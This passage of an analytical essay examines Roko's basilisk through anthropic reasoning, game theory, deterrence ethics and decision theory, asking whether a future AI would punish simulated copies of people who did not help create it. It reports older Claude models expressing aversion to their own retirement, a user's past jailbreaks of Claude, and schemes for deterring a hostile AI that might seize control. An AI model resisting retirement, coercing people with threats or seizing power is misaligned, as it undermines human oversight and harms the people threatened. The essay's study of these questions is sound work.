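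pN/(pN + 1) = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5

The two rules agree fairly closely when there are few replays, but they move apart as the number rises:

| Replays if the AI runs any | Worlds keep their prior weights | Worlds also weighted by observers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Under the first rule, her credence can never exceed p, however many replays the AI runs. Harris, who summarises a paper on simulation arguments by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, makes a similar point about Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. Bostrom's argument can be only as strong as our belief that simulated people greatly outnumber everyone else.

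The rules differ over whether her existence is evidence. Under the first rule it is not, because somebody would have her experiences whether or not there were any replays. The second rule follows from the *self-indication assumption*, under which a person's existence is evidence for worlds that contain more people she could be. *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption* gives the example of a coin toss that creates one person if it lands heads and ten if it lands tails. Someone who knows only that the toss created her should think tails ten times as likely as heads.

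Philosophers argue about the same issue in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters flip a fair coin and wake Beauty on Monday if it lands heads, or on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. On Tuesday she doesn't remember the Monday waking. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be one half, because the coin is fair. Others say it should be one third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. Carroll describes a cosmological version, in which someone favours a theory of a larger universe merely because such a universe is more likely to contain someone like him. Carroll says there is no agreed procedure for such cases.

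Each rule has an awkward consequence. Under the second, an AI with only a one-in-a-million chance of ever running replays could make a person 99.9% confident of being a replay, provided it would run a billion of them. The first seems more sensible, but under it, if she somehow learned that she was the original, her credence that an AI will ever run the replays should fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million, although she would have learned nothing about computers or about what any AI would want.

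A more general formula shows where the disagreement lies. In any world with k replays, she is k times as likely to be a replay as to be the original, by Elga's principle. Adding up over all the worlds gives

odds of being a replay = expected number of replays, *given that she is the original*

If p is her forecast on the assumption that she is living in the real world, the expected number of replays is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so her credence that she is a replay should be one half. If p already allows for the possibility that she is a replay, the first rule applies and her credence stays near 0.001. Thomas uses this kind of expectation in *Simulation Expectation*, and points out that ordinary evidence is informative about the basic level of reality on the assumption that one is not simulated. That favours one half if her 0.001 came from reading about technology. But a person who finds one half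 incredible could also conclude that 0.001 was much too high, since it implies an average of one punished replay for every real person in her position.

Most reasons for simulating the past have nothing to do with punishment. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that future historians will run 1,000 harmless replays of her. Under the second rule, there are an expected 10 harmless replays and 1 threatened replay for each original, so her chance of being under threat falls from one half to 1 in 12. Under the first rule, it stays at about 1 in 1,000.

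The opening post of *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* argues for a high probability in a different way. Its author supposes that one person in ten thousand thinks about the basilisk in the real world, but nearly everyone does in a universe that AIs have filled with simulations of people thinking about it. Thinking about the basilisk would then multiply the odds of being in the simulated universe by ten thousand, enough to raise a prior of 0.001 to about 91%.

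This reasoning treats the thinker as a random draw from everybody who exists. Someone thinking about parsnips could use it to conclude that the universe is probably full of simulated people thinking about parsnips. The author noticed that it would work for any such hypothesis and might lead to solipsism, and later suggested in the comments that it could be flawed. If the woman compares herself only with people who share her experiences, as under the first rule, the factor of ten thousand disappears, because both worlds contain at least one such person.

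### Why an AI might not run the replays

p depends mainly on what an AI would choose to do. The Philosophy Defense Force had a good reason to make Dup, because Dr. Evil was still deciding and could read its letter. But an AI that runs replays after the original's death gains nothing causally, because nothing a replay does can bring the AI into existence sooner (Reply B). A policy-based AI might still see another kind of reason to run them.

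The AI might also be unsure whether it is in a simulation itself. In 2007, three years before Roko's post, Rolf Nelson proposed using this doubt to deter a dangerous AI. People would publicly promise that if they succeeded in building a friendly AI, they would ask it to simulate the dangerous AI they might have built instead, with the same observations the real one would have had. They would switch the simulated AI off if it tried to destroy humanity and let it achieve its goal if it spared humanity. A real dangerous AI that knew of this promise could not be sure it was real.

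In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted the resemblance to Dr. Evil. In a toy model on the same blog, seizing everything is worth 1 to the AI if its world is real and 0 if it is a simulation, while leaving people reasonable freedom is worth 0.999 either way. If the AI gives a credence s to being in a simulation, seizing everything has an expected value of 1 − s, so leaving people reasonable freedom is better whenever s is above 0.001. The threshold is this low because the AI gives up only 0.001 by leaving people that freedom if its world is real.

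The same reasoning applies to an AI deciding whether to punish replays. Punishing them has no causal benefit for the AI, so even a slight suspicion that someone is testing how it treats people would count against doing it.

Nelson did not think the proposal was reliable. He wrote that people "would brush this off as an idiotic argument" if somebody used it on them, and he guessed that Elga would not really surrender in Dr. Evil's place. His updated list of problems, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), includes the possibility that whatever leads humans to ignore simulation arguments would lead other powerful minds to ignore them too. An AI might also have a policy of disregarding coercion, or give more weight to other reasons for thinking it was in a simulation. Once people were safe, they might not bother to keep their promise.

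Several of these weaknesses also affect the basilisk, which depends on a person taking such a threat seriously. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* adds that the agents who worry most about future blackmail are blackmailers. An AI that believed such threats would try to placate whoever might be simulating it, and that probably would not involve spending resources on people who died long ago. The commenter allows one exception, an AI that fears being punished for failing to punish. But its simulator would need a reason to care about those people, and might also be wondering who was simulating it.

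## Why punish once the deed is done

According to Reply B, a rational AI gains nothing by punishing people for a choice they have already made. But human societies punish past choices all the time, and few people call that irrational. A city fines a driver for where she parked yesterday, although the fine can't change where she parked. Whether the AI's case is different depends on what punishment is for.

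### Four purposes of punishment

People usually justify punishment with one or more of four purposes. *Deterrence* discourages the offender or other people from offending in future. *Prevention* makes it physically harder for the offender to do the same thing again, as prison does. *Reform* changes her so that she no longer wants to. *Retribution* gives her what she deserves, whether or not any good comes of it.

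A parking fine deters because it affects where the fined driver and others will park tomorrow. If the city were going to ban cars at midnight, the last fine of the evening would deter nobody, and the city would need some other reason to collect it.

The AI is in much the same position as that city. The offence is failing to help create the AI, and nobody can commit it once the AI exists, so there is nothing left to prevent. The AI cannot deter or reform the original either, because she is dead. It could try to reform her recreation, but if it wanted a more generous person it could build one. Deterrence still matters only if other agents are watching and will later make choices that the AI cares about.

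Retribution most easily explains punishment after the deed, since it doesn't depend on influencing the future. But the AI would have to punish the right person, and if R3 is true, the recreation only seems to remember refusing to help. Most people who believe in retribution also think that a punishment should fit the wrong, and Roko admitted that this one was unjust. Still, an AI might want retribution without caring about either restriction.

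### A game with two moves

A simple game makes Reply B more precise. The original first chooses whether to help. The AI sees her choice, then either punishes her recreation or spares it. Suppose her help raises the AI's payoff by 100 and punishing lowers it by 1. For the original, helping lowers her payoff by 10 and the punishment lowers it by 50. This counts the recreation's pain as her own, so Reply B has to work here without support from Reply A.

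| | AI punishes | AI spares |
|---|---|---|
| Original helps | AI 99, original −60 | AI 100, original −10 |
| Original does not help | AI −1, original −50 | AI 0, original 0 |

Game theorists solve such games by *backward induction*, starting from the last move. If the original helped, the AI gets 100 by sparing the copy and 99 by punishing it. If she did not help, the AI gets 0 by sparing the copy and −1 by punishing it. Either way, it does better by 1 if it spares the copy. The original can work this out beforehand, so she expects to lose 10 if she helps and nothing if she doesn't, and she does not help.

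The AI ends up with 0. If she had been certain that it would punish her for refusing, she would have helped, because losing 10 is better than losing 50. The AI would then have had 100 without having to punish anyone. This missed 100 is the main reason to doubt Reply B, and it raises the question of whether the AI could gain by adopting a policy of punishment in advance. But it doesn't change the payoffs at the last move, when the 100 has already been won or lost.

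The AI's threat meets an older standard of rational play, the *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player could do better by changing plans while the other's plan stayed the same. Suppose the original plans to help and the AI plans to punish only if she refuses. She loses 10 by helping and would lose 50 by refusing. The AI already gets its maximum of 100, since she helps and it never has to punish her. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the AI would abandon its plan to punish if she did refuse.

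The economist Reinhard Selten introduced *subgame perfection* in 1965 to deal with such cases. According to Econlib, it eliminates equilibria that make no economic sense. A set of plans is subgame perfect if each player's plan is best from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never expect to reach. The AI's plan fails at the point where the original has refused, because punishing then gives the AI −1 and sparing gives it 0. Only the plans found by backward induction pass, in which the AI always spares and the original doesn't help.

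### The chain store

Selten also found a case in which this kind of reasoning seems to lead to a bad choice. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), a chain has branches in twenty towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and each sees what happened to the earlier ones. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

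In the twentieth town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market if the competitor enters, and the competitor will therefore enter. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would not deter the twentieth competitor, and the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All twenty competitors enter, and the chain earns 2 in each town, for a total of 40.

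Few managers would play like this. Suppose the chain instead fights anyone who enters in the first seventeen towns and shares the last three. If that scares off all seventeen, it earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them enter and it fights them all, it earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, slightly better than 40. Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning", and thought that explaining people's actual behavior would require a theory of limited rationality.

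The chain does well by fighting at a loss in the early towns because this influences the later ones, and even under the aggressive plan it stops fighting in the last three. An AI dealing with a dead person, who will never make another choice, is in the same position as the chain in the twentieth and last town, with no later decision to influence, so the paradox doesn't support the basilisk.

### Carrying out a deterrent threat that failed

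During the Cold War, philosophers had a practical reason to ask whether anyone should carry out a threat that had failed to deter. If one superpower destroyed another in a surprise attack, the survivors could still launch their missiles. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out the argument that they would be inflicting great harm "for no useful purpose", since retaliation comes only after deterrence has failed. This is the same argument as Reply B, applied to a case where many more people would be harmed.

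Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that is confident its threat will prevent an attack, but only if it intends to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka argues that forming the intention to retaliate would be right, because it would very probably prevent a disaster without harming anyone. Yet a rational and morally good leader could not form it. She could vow to retaliate, but she would know that if the attack came, she would have conclusive reasons not to.

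Kavka explains the conflict by distinguishing between forming an intention and carrying it out. The reasons for both are usually the same, as when someone intends to see a dentist because she has reasons to see one. But a deterrent intention is useful because of its effect on other people, and if it works, the person never has to act on it. It can therefore be worth forming even when acting on it would not be worthwhile. Kavka was writing mainly about moral reasons, but the same conflict arises in the game, where making the threat could gain 100 and carrying it out can only lose 1.

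A defender who cannot make a threat credible herself can delegate it. Kavka mentions people known for being eager to punish, machines that retaliate automatically, and the defender's future self, if she can change her values enough. *Credible Commitments*, a set of course notes from the University of California San Diego, describes other methods, such as reducing one's freedom of action or changing one's future payoffs.

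These methods have to be in place before the other side acts. The AI cannot use any of them in time, because it doesn't exist when the original makes her choice. Its builders could program it to punish, but then the threat would be theirs. The AI would be one of Kavka's automatic machines, and its rationality would not be the reason it punished.

The philosopher David Gauthier once defended carrying out failed threats. As MacIntosh (1991) explains in *Retaliation Rationalized*, Gauthier started from cases in which an agent does best by intending an act but not by performing it. He argued that the intention is then rational, and that this makes the act rational too. Suppose the AI could have threatened the original before she chose, and gave the threat a 2% chance of working. If it expected to punish her whenever the threat failed, threatening would have an expected value of

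0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × (−1) = 1.02

This is more than the 0 the AI would expect without a threat, so on Gauthier's early view the AI should make the threat and carry it out if the threat fails. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, denied that acting on an intention must be rational because forming it was.

Gauthier later changed his mind too. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he compares threats with assurances. In one example, two farmers could help each other with the harvest. One farmer's crops ripen a week before her neighbour's, but she is about to retire to Florida, so she will gain nothing by returning his help, and he knows it. Unless she can sincerely assure him that she will return it, he won't help her, and they will both be worse off. Gauthier thinks it is rational for her to give the assurance and keep it, because she ends up better off than if she had never given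 it.

In Gauthier's other story, two neighbours maintain a lane together, and one plans to stop. The other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair if he does. If he stops anyway and she carries out her threat, she has no usable lane. Without the threat, she would have maintained the lane alone, which would have been annoying but better than no lane. Gauthier concludes that carrying out a failed threat is normally irrational, and that a rational person who realises this cannot sincerely make one.

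By this test, the AI should treat rewards and punishments differently. If it could assure the original of a reward, and she helped because of that, it would have 99 after giving up 1 to reward her, compared with 0 if it had offered nothing, so it should give the reward. If it threatened her and she refused, it would have −1 after punishing, compared with 0 if it had never threatened her, so it should spare her.

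Gauthier objects to carrying out a failed threat because the whole plan, including the threat, has turned out to be a loss. His answer to Kavka's toxin puzzle shows that he isn't simply returning to the idea that only future consequences matter. In the puzzle, a rich scholar offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning that would make you ill for a day. He is very good at detecting intentions, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka thinks a rational person would not drink the toxin. Gauthier thinks she would, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than what she would have had without the intention. He thinks this even though the drinking comes too late to affect the payment, just as the punishment comes too late to affect the original's choice.

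So someone can reject causal decision theory's strictly forward-looking reasoning and still agree with Reply B about a single threat. Gauthier allows an exception for a threat that is part of a wider policy, if the policy's benefits outweigh the loss from carrying out the threat.

### What it would cost to run one brain

Calling the punishment a waste of resources makes it sound expensive, but a rough estimate suggests that it wouldn't be. Suppose that each of a brain's 10¹⁴ connections passes on one signal a second on average, and that a computer needs about 100 operations to work out the effect of each signal:

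10¹⁴ connections × 1 signal per second × 100 operations = 10¹⁶ operations per second

The best AI chips of the mid-2020s perform roughly 10¹² operations per joule of energy, so this would take about 10 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric kettles. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $9,000 a year. If a faithful copy also had to track the chemistry inside each cell, it might need a million times as much computing, and so 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten nuclear reactors.

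Both figures are small for a superintelligence with abundant energy, even if its chips were no better than ours. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and an AI with many solar collectors in space might capture a millionth of that.

| Model of the brain | Power needed | Share of the power humanity uses now | Share of a millionth of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
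| Signals between neurons | 10 kilowatts | 1 part in 2 billion | 1 part in 40 quadrillion |
| A million times more detail | 10 gigawatts | 1 part in 2,000 | 1 part in 40 billion |

One part in 2 billion of a $50,000 annual income is a four-hundredth of a cent. Punishing a million people would take a million times the shares in the table, and in most cases the AI could still easily supply that. But an AI with only humanity's present power supply could not run a million copies of the detailed model, which would need 500 times that supply.

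Reply B therefore depends on the AI gaining nothing by punishing, not on the resources punishment uses. In the game, the AI spares the recreation because punishing has a payoff of −1 and sparing has a payoff of 0, and it would do the same if the loss were a millionth of that. But if the AI gained some amount g by punishing, it would punish whenever g was greater than the loss. If punishing used few resources, a tiny gain would be enough. So the argument that punishment would be a waste leaves no comfortable margin of safety unless the gain is zero or something else counts against punishing.

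An AI like the one Roko described, which acts for humanity's good, would count the recreation's suffering as a harm, provided that the recreation was conscious, and this harm would not shrink as computers improved. A utilitarian AI might accept such a harm to save many lives, but by the time it could punish anyone, those lives would already have been saved or lost. The RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that a Friendly AI, meaning one that reliably preserves human values, would do such a thing with probability "~0". Yudkowsky added that if he expected it from some particular design, he would build a different AI.

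An AI that did not care about people would only have to weigh the electricity used for punishment against any gain from it. Two kinds of gain could matter to such an AI even if it followed causal decision theory.

### If somebody is still watching

The first is reputation. The original can no longer respond to anything the AI does, but other agents might, and Lewis noted that retaliation can have a real purpose when a defender has staked a reputation on it. In that case B1 is false, because the punishment could change how someone else behaves later.

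Research after Selten explained how this could work even among rational players. Trockel (1986) lists several such papers, including one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and another by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, both from 1982. Their main idea is that competitors may not be quite sure what the chain wants, since it might be spiteful and enjoy a price war. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, so that later competitors will think it might be spiteful.

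A very small doubt is enough. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor should stay out if it thinks a price war is more than 50% likely. In the last town only a spiteful chain would fight, so the competitor there must be more than 50% confident that the chain is spiteful. One town earlier, an ordinary chain might also fight to protect its reputation, so a suspicion of just over 25% is enough. The required suspicion halves with each additional town still to come. In the first of twenty towns it is

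(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

An AI that will face many rivals, one after another, could therefore gain by appearing vengeful. If punishing a recreation took almost no resources, even a small gain would make it worthwhile.

However, the basilisk's punishment would be a strange way to build that reputation. It would have to teach something useful to agents who could still help or harm the AI. They could not repeat the original's offence, since the AI already exists. They might infer that it punishes anyone who fails to serve it, but it could show them that more clearly by threatening them directly and punishing those who disobeyed, without needing the records of someone who died a century earlier.

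They would also have trouble checking that the punishment had happened. A simulation runs inside the AI's computers, and an AI that can simulate a person can surely fake a recording of one. Unless outsiders could inspect the computation, pretending to punish would work as well as punishing. Yudkowsky similarly argued, in a passage that LessWrong's wiki quotes, that a blackmailing AI would much prefer to have the original person herself believe in the punishment without using any resources to carry it out.

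The reputation might also do the AI more harm than good. Other agents would find it hard to coexist with one that punishes people who never made any agreement with it, over a demand it never sent them, and its rivals would have a reason to unite against it. An AI powerful enough not to worry about that would also have little need of a reputation. Some AI might fall between these cases, with enough rivals to want to look frightening but too few to fear an alliance, though even this AI would have better ways to frighten them.

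The danger is greater for people who are still alive when the AI arrives. An AI struggling for control might make an example of a few opponents to intimidate the rest, as human dictators have often done. But someone who had actively fought it would make a more useful example than someone who had once read about it and kept her savings.

### An AI that wants revenge

The second possible gain is the punishment itself. Suppose the AI places a value v on retribution for its own sake when the original has not helped. Punishing then yields v − 1, so the AI punishes whenever v is greater than 1. If the original knows about v, she can predict the punishment by the same backward induction as before, so she helps.

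Such an AI can be instrumentally rational, because instrumental rationality only requires an agent to choose good means to its ends, whatever they are. A person who spends years and a fortune on ruining an old enemy may be cruel and unhappy, but she is not miscalculating if that is what she wants most. Kavka uses an agent like this to show that somebody could form the intention that a good leader could not. This "vengeful agent" wants to punish serious and unjust offences, however much that harms other people. B2 is still true of such an agent, because punishing gives it the revenge it wants.

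Reply B therefore also depends on the premise that the AI has no such goal. Roko's argument doesn't give the AI one, but the AI's builders might do so deliberately, or the AI might learn the human desire for revenge from the human writing it was trained on. Because computing is cheap, even a mild desire to punish might be enough if none of the AI's other goals opposed it.

But a vengeful AI doesn't fit the basilisk argument well. It would punish whatever it resented, and it would have no particular reason to resent a failure to donate. It might be more likely to resent people who had tried to stop it, or its own builders for how they treated it. Helping to create it would not reliably protect anyone, and would make such an AI more likely to exist. Anyone who took this possibility seriously would have a better reason to oppose building vengeful AIs than to help build one and hope for its gratitude.

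Whether AIs will have such goals depends on how people build and train them, so it can't be predicted from game theory alone. The LessWrong post *Basilisk-lite* (datawitch, 2026) provides a little anecdotal evidence about current language models on a related worry. It responds to people who avoid using AI because they fear that future models will judge them for how they treated earlier ones. datawitch had cursed at early versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and had often used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The transcripts are in an archive that datawitch's present Claude agents can search, and datawitch has occasionally asked them what they think of it.

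The replies were mixed. Mythos, one of Anthropic's newer models, always condemned the jailbreaks, and in one reply called them "a real wrong", but added that they had not been done to it. It was milder about the swearing. It thought earlier versions had been right to respond to the abuse as they tended to, with compassion and as a sign of stress. datawitch concludes that the fear is "massively overstated".

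This is one user's experience with models that a company trained to be considerate to its customers, and the models were judging the person they were talking to. Their answers show that a model can condemn how someone treated its predecessors without showing any obvious wish for revenge. The answers are weak evidence of what a superintelligence with different training would want, and the wrong the models condemned was mistreating an AI, not failing to help create one.

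Another LessWrong post from the same week, *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026), reports that many older Claude models express a strong aversion to their own retirement and that newer ones express much less. Fiora Starlight, who wrote it on behalf of a research group that objects to how companies retire their models, suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. If so, the calm answers that datawitch received may partly reflect the same adaptation, and would be weaker evidence that the models hold no grudges. But a model can dislike the prospect of retirement without wanting to punish the people responsible, much as most people who dread losing their jobs do not plan revenge on their employers.

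## When a policy of punishing could pay

The best case against Reply B starts from the two-move game, where the AI missed out on 100 because the original could tell that it would spare her. An AI that doesn't exist yet cannot threaten anyone, but if the original could predict how it would behave, she might have helped an AI that would punish and ignored one that wouldn't.

### Alice and Bob

Roko's argument can be simplified to two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives now, and Bob is a computer program that will start running after her death. Alice is certain of this and has a complete copy of Bob's source code. As in the game, helping Bob lowers Alice's payoff by 10 and raises his by 100, while punishing Alice lowers hers by 50 and his by 1.

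Suppose Bob's code amounts to "punish Alice unless she helped". Alice reads it and helps, because she would lose 10 by helping and 50 by being punished. Bob gets 100. If the code amounts to "leave Alice alone", she does nothing and Bob gets 0. Bob therefore gets 100 more with the punishing program, although neither program ever punishes anyone.

Alice responds to the copy in front of her, and Bob later behaves as she expected because he runs the same code, so his later behavior doesn't have to affect her earlier choice.

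Having the code also lets Alice recognize empty threats. If Bob follows causal decision theory, she can see that when the time comes he will compare −1 for punishing with 0 for sparing her, and leave her alone. The threat is real only if Bob takes into account that she has read his code. Under a policy-based theory, he would reason that Alice has already run his decision procedure in her head to predict what he will do. Whatever the procedure outputs now, it also output then, so she helped if the output is "punish" and refused if it is "spare".

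Unlike Alice, a person living now has to guess what the AI will do, because nobody has written the superintelligence's source code.

### An AI that already knows she refused

Suppose the AI exists and its records show that the original didn't help. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss two cases in which an agent also already knows how things turned out.

In one case, Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers her a ride to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a causal theorist won't pay because she has nothing more to gain by it. An evidential theorist won't pay either, because she already knows she is safe, and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would just be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the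 driver leaves them there. A functional theorist would pay, so she gets the ride.

The evidential theorist's answer may be surprising, since she takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. But there she can't see into the opaque box, so her choice is evidence about its contents. In Yudkowsky and Soares's other case, both boxes are transparent. If she can already see the million dollars, taking one box gives her no new evidence, so she takes both. An AI that knows the original refused to help is in the same position, because punishing the recreation would give it no new evidence about what the original did.

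The AI must reason in two unusual ways to conclude that it should punish. It must rank policies, such as "punish everyone who refused" and "spare everyone", as though it didn't yet know what the original had done. It must also treat her guess as depending on its policy, even though the policy did not cause the guess. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses these as separate ideas. An AI that accepted only the first would still spare the copy, because nothing it decides after the original's death could have caused her to guess differently.

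| Theory the AI follows | Sets aside what it knows about her choice? | Counts links that are not causal? | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | No | No | Spares |
| Evidential | No | Yes | Spares |
| Causal, but choosing between policies | Yes | No | Spares |
| Functional or updateless | Yes | Yes | Punishes if her guess depended closely enough on its policy |

An AI might start with one decision theory and switch to another. Soares and Fallenstein consider a causal AI that can rewrite itself and will soon play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. The AI should rewrite itself to cooperate before it is copied, since the copy will inherit the change, but once the copy exists it sees no reason to, since the change would no longer affect the copy. In general, a causal AI would rewrite itself to do well in Newcomb-like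 problems that begin after the rewriting, but it would keep doing badly in those that had already begun.

Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a flaw, because anyone who had obtained the AI's original code could exploit it. But it protects the original person, because she made her guess before the AI existed. If an AI starts out with causal decision theory, improving itself in this way would not give it a reason to punish her.

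A 2026 LessWrong post defending the basilisk against the usual objections grants that no causal path runs from the AI's success back to an earlier human decision, but replies that shared reasoning connects them, as it connects the choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem. An AI that already counts such connections could accept this reply, but a causal AI would have no reason to start counting them. The AI would therefore need a policy-based theory from the beginning, either because its builders chose one or because its training happened to produce one. That could happen, since Yudkowsky and Soares think such a theory is the correct account of rational choice and developed it with AI in mind.

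Only the AI that makes the threat or offer needs an acausal decision theory. *Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?* describes a scheme much like Rolf Nelson's, in which a friendly AI simulates hostile ones and rewards those that spare humanity. A commenter points out that a hostile AI could go along with this for causal reasons, but that setting up the scheme seems to make sense for the friendly AI only under an acausal theory.

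### How well she would have to guess

Let *a* be the probability that the original's prediction matches the AI's real policy. She helps if she predicts punishment and refuses if she doesn't. If the AI's policy is to punish refusal, she foresees this with probability *a* and helps. Otherwise she refuses and the AI punishes her recreation:

value of punishing = 100a − (1 − a)

If its policy is to spare everyone, she helps only when she wrongly fears it:

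value of sparing = 100(1 − a)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of punishing:

100(2a − 1) − (1 − a) = 201a − 101

This is positive when *a* is above 101/201, or about 0.5025.

| Chance that she guesses right | Punishing | Sparing | Advantage of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 48.49 | 51 | −2.51 |
| 0.50 | 49.50 | 50 | −0.50 |
| 0.51 | 50.51 | 49 | 1.51 |
| 0.60 | 59.60 | 40 | 19.60 |
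| 0.99 | 98.99 | 1 | 97.99 |

The policy has a net benefit if her predictions are even slightly better than chance, but not otherwise. A policy-based AI therefore doesn't need anyone to predict its choices as accurately as Alice predicts Bob's.

The accuracy she needs depends on how much her help is worth compared with the cost of punishing her. If her help is worth H and punishing her costs c, the threshold is (H + c)/(2H + c). When H and c are equal, she has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. When H is a million times c, any accuracy above about 50.00003% is enough.

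Even a small donation could matter to Roko's AI, which would care about deaths it could have prevented. If building the AI takes thirty years and a trillion dollars, and progress is proportional to spending, $1,000 brings it forward by about one second, in which about two people die. But the AI would also count the suffering of a conscious recreation as a reason not to punish.

The single number *a* also hides something important. Let h₁ be the chance that she helps if the AI's policy is to punish, and h₀ the chance that she helps if its policy is to spare. Punishing pays if

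100(h₁ − h₀) > 1 − h₁

So she can be right nearly all the time without giving the AI any reason to punish her. Suppose 95% of the AIs that people might build would spare her, and she assumes that whichever one they build will. She is right 95% of the time, but she would also refuse to help the other 5%, so h₁ and h₀ are both 0, and an AI that punishes her loses 1. Her guess matters to the AI only if she would have guessed differently had its policy been different.

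### Whether anyone could make that guess

In a 2014 Reddit discussion, Yudkowsky explained that under timeless decision theory, two agents have to know certain things about each other before they can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even if both are trying to. He said that "there is literally nobody on Earth, including me, who has the knowledge" to set themselves up for the basilisk's kind of blackmail, even deliberately. He also asked why anyone would try. Two agents who hope to cooperate both benefit from understanding each other, but a victim has no reason to study a blackmailer so closely that the threat becomes worth carrying out.

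The 2026 post replies that the victim needn't understand most of a superintelligence's mind, because most of it has no bearing on whether to punish. It argues that the only complexity that matters is in the reasoning for punishing, which human beings can clearly follow.

If "should I punish?" had an answer that any good reasoner could work out, a person might predict a superintelligence's answer without knowing how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 if both work, even if their designs differ. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* gives the example of a person who knows nothing about a calculator's circuits but predicts that it will answer 76 when asked for 34 + 42.

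But someone can know an argument that the AI will consider without knowing what it will conclude. A beginner at chess knows that a grandmaster would like to capture her opponent's queen, but he can't tell whether she will do it on this move, because it might lose her the game. The AI's decision would depend on its values, its decision theory, who else might be watching, and perhaps on arguments that no human has thought of. A person who knows only the short argument for punishing will therefore make the same guess whether or not the AI would punish.

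The post's author considers whether an AI could work through the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignore the result. The author answers that if the AI can logically discard the reasoning, the human must have been wrong to find it sound. That seems right, but it doesn't support the basilisk argument, because a human who makes that mistake has predicted punishment from an AI that will not punish.

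People who think about the basilisk also reach different conclusions, which suggests that the question is harder than adding two numbers. But punishing might still be worthwhile for the AI if a few of them could get it right. Suppose a share t of people can work out its policy, and everyone else assumes that it will spare them. Punishing is then worthwhile if 100t is greater than 1 − t, which is true when t is above 1/101, or about 1%. So Yudkowsky's objection requires almost everyone, not just most people, to lack the relevant knowledge.

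How a person arrives at her guess may matter too. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a predictor can do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, the predictor could guess from your nationality alone. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, this is only a statistical correlation, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this is a serious problem, because most ways of predicting people rely on such correlations, and the theory was supposed to explain why people should take one box.

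The same point is reassuring when applied to the basilisk. Someone who expects an AI to be vindictive because she is a pessimist or has seen films about vindictive machines has not modelled its decision procedure. A functional AI would ignore her guess even if people like her were usually right.

People's fear of punishment might be correlated with whether the AI they build punishes, and an AI that counted every correlation would include this one. Language models learn from human writing, so a society full of stories about vengeful machines might be more likely to build one. That would raise *a* above one half. But people who fear punishment also have a reason to design AIs that will not punish, as Yudkowsky proposed to do. If that effect were stronger, fear would be more common where AIs were less likely to punish, *a* would be below one half, and punishing would be worse for the AI than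 not punishing, even if it used no resources. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

### Being believed for free

Yudkowsky also objects, as mentioned in the discussion of reputation, that the AI would rather make a believable threat than carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player would most like to betray while the other cooperates. For a blackmailing AI, betraying means punishing no one, whether they gave in or refused.

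Suppose the original has a chance b of believing in the punishment, and that b is the same whatever the AI's policy is. Then punishing is worth 100b − (1 − b), while sparing is worth 100b. Sparing is better by 1 − b, so the two are equal only if she is certain to believe. If b is 0.9, the AI can expect 90 from her without punishing anyone, and a policy of punishing would reduce this to 89.9.

A person's fear, however strong, does not by itself give the AI a reason to punish her. She would also have to be able to tell an AI that would carry out its threat from one that would not, even though both would benefit if she believed the threat. Finding the basilisk argument frightening, or even convincing, does not enable her to do this.

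The 2026 post answers the related worry about resources. The AI could decide to punish only in worlds that have some randomly distributed and fairly improbable feature, so it would use no resources on punishment in most worlds. This is reasonable because a threat doesn't have to be certain to be worth avoiding. In the game, the original loses 10 by helping and 50 if the AI punishes her, so she will help if punishment follows refusal more than one time in five.

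Rationing at that rate cuts the cost of a failed threat from 1 to about 0.2, and the advantage of punishing becomes

100(2a − 1) − 0.2(1 − a)

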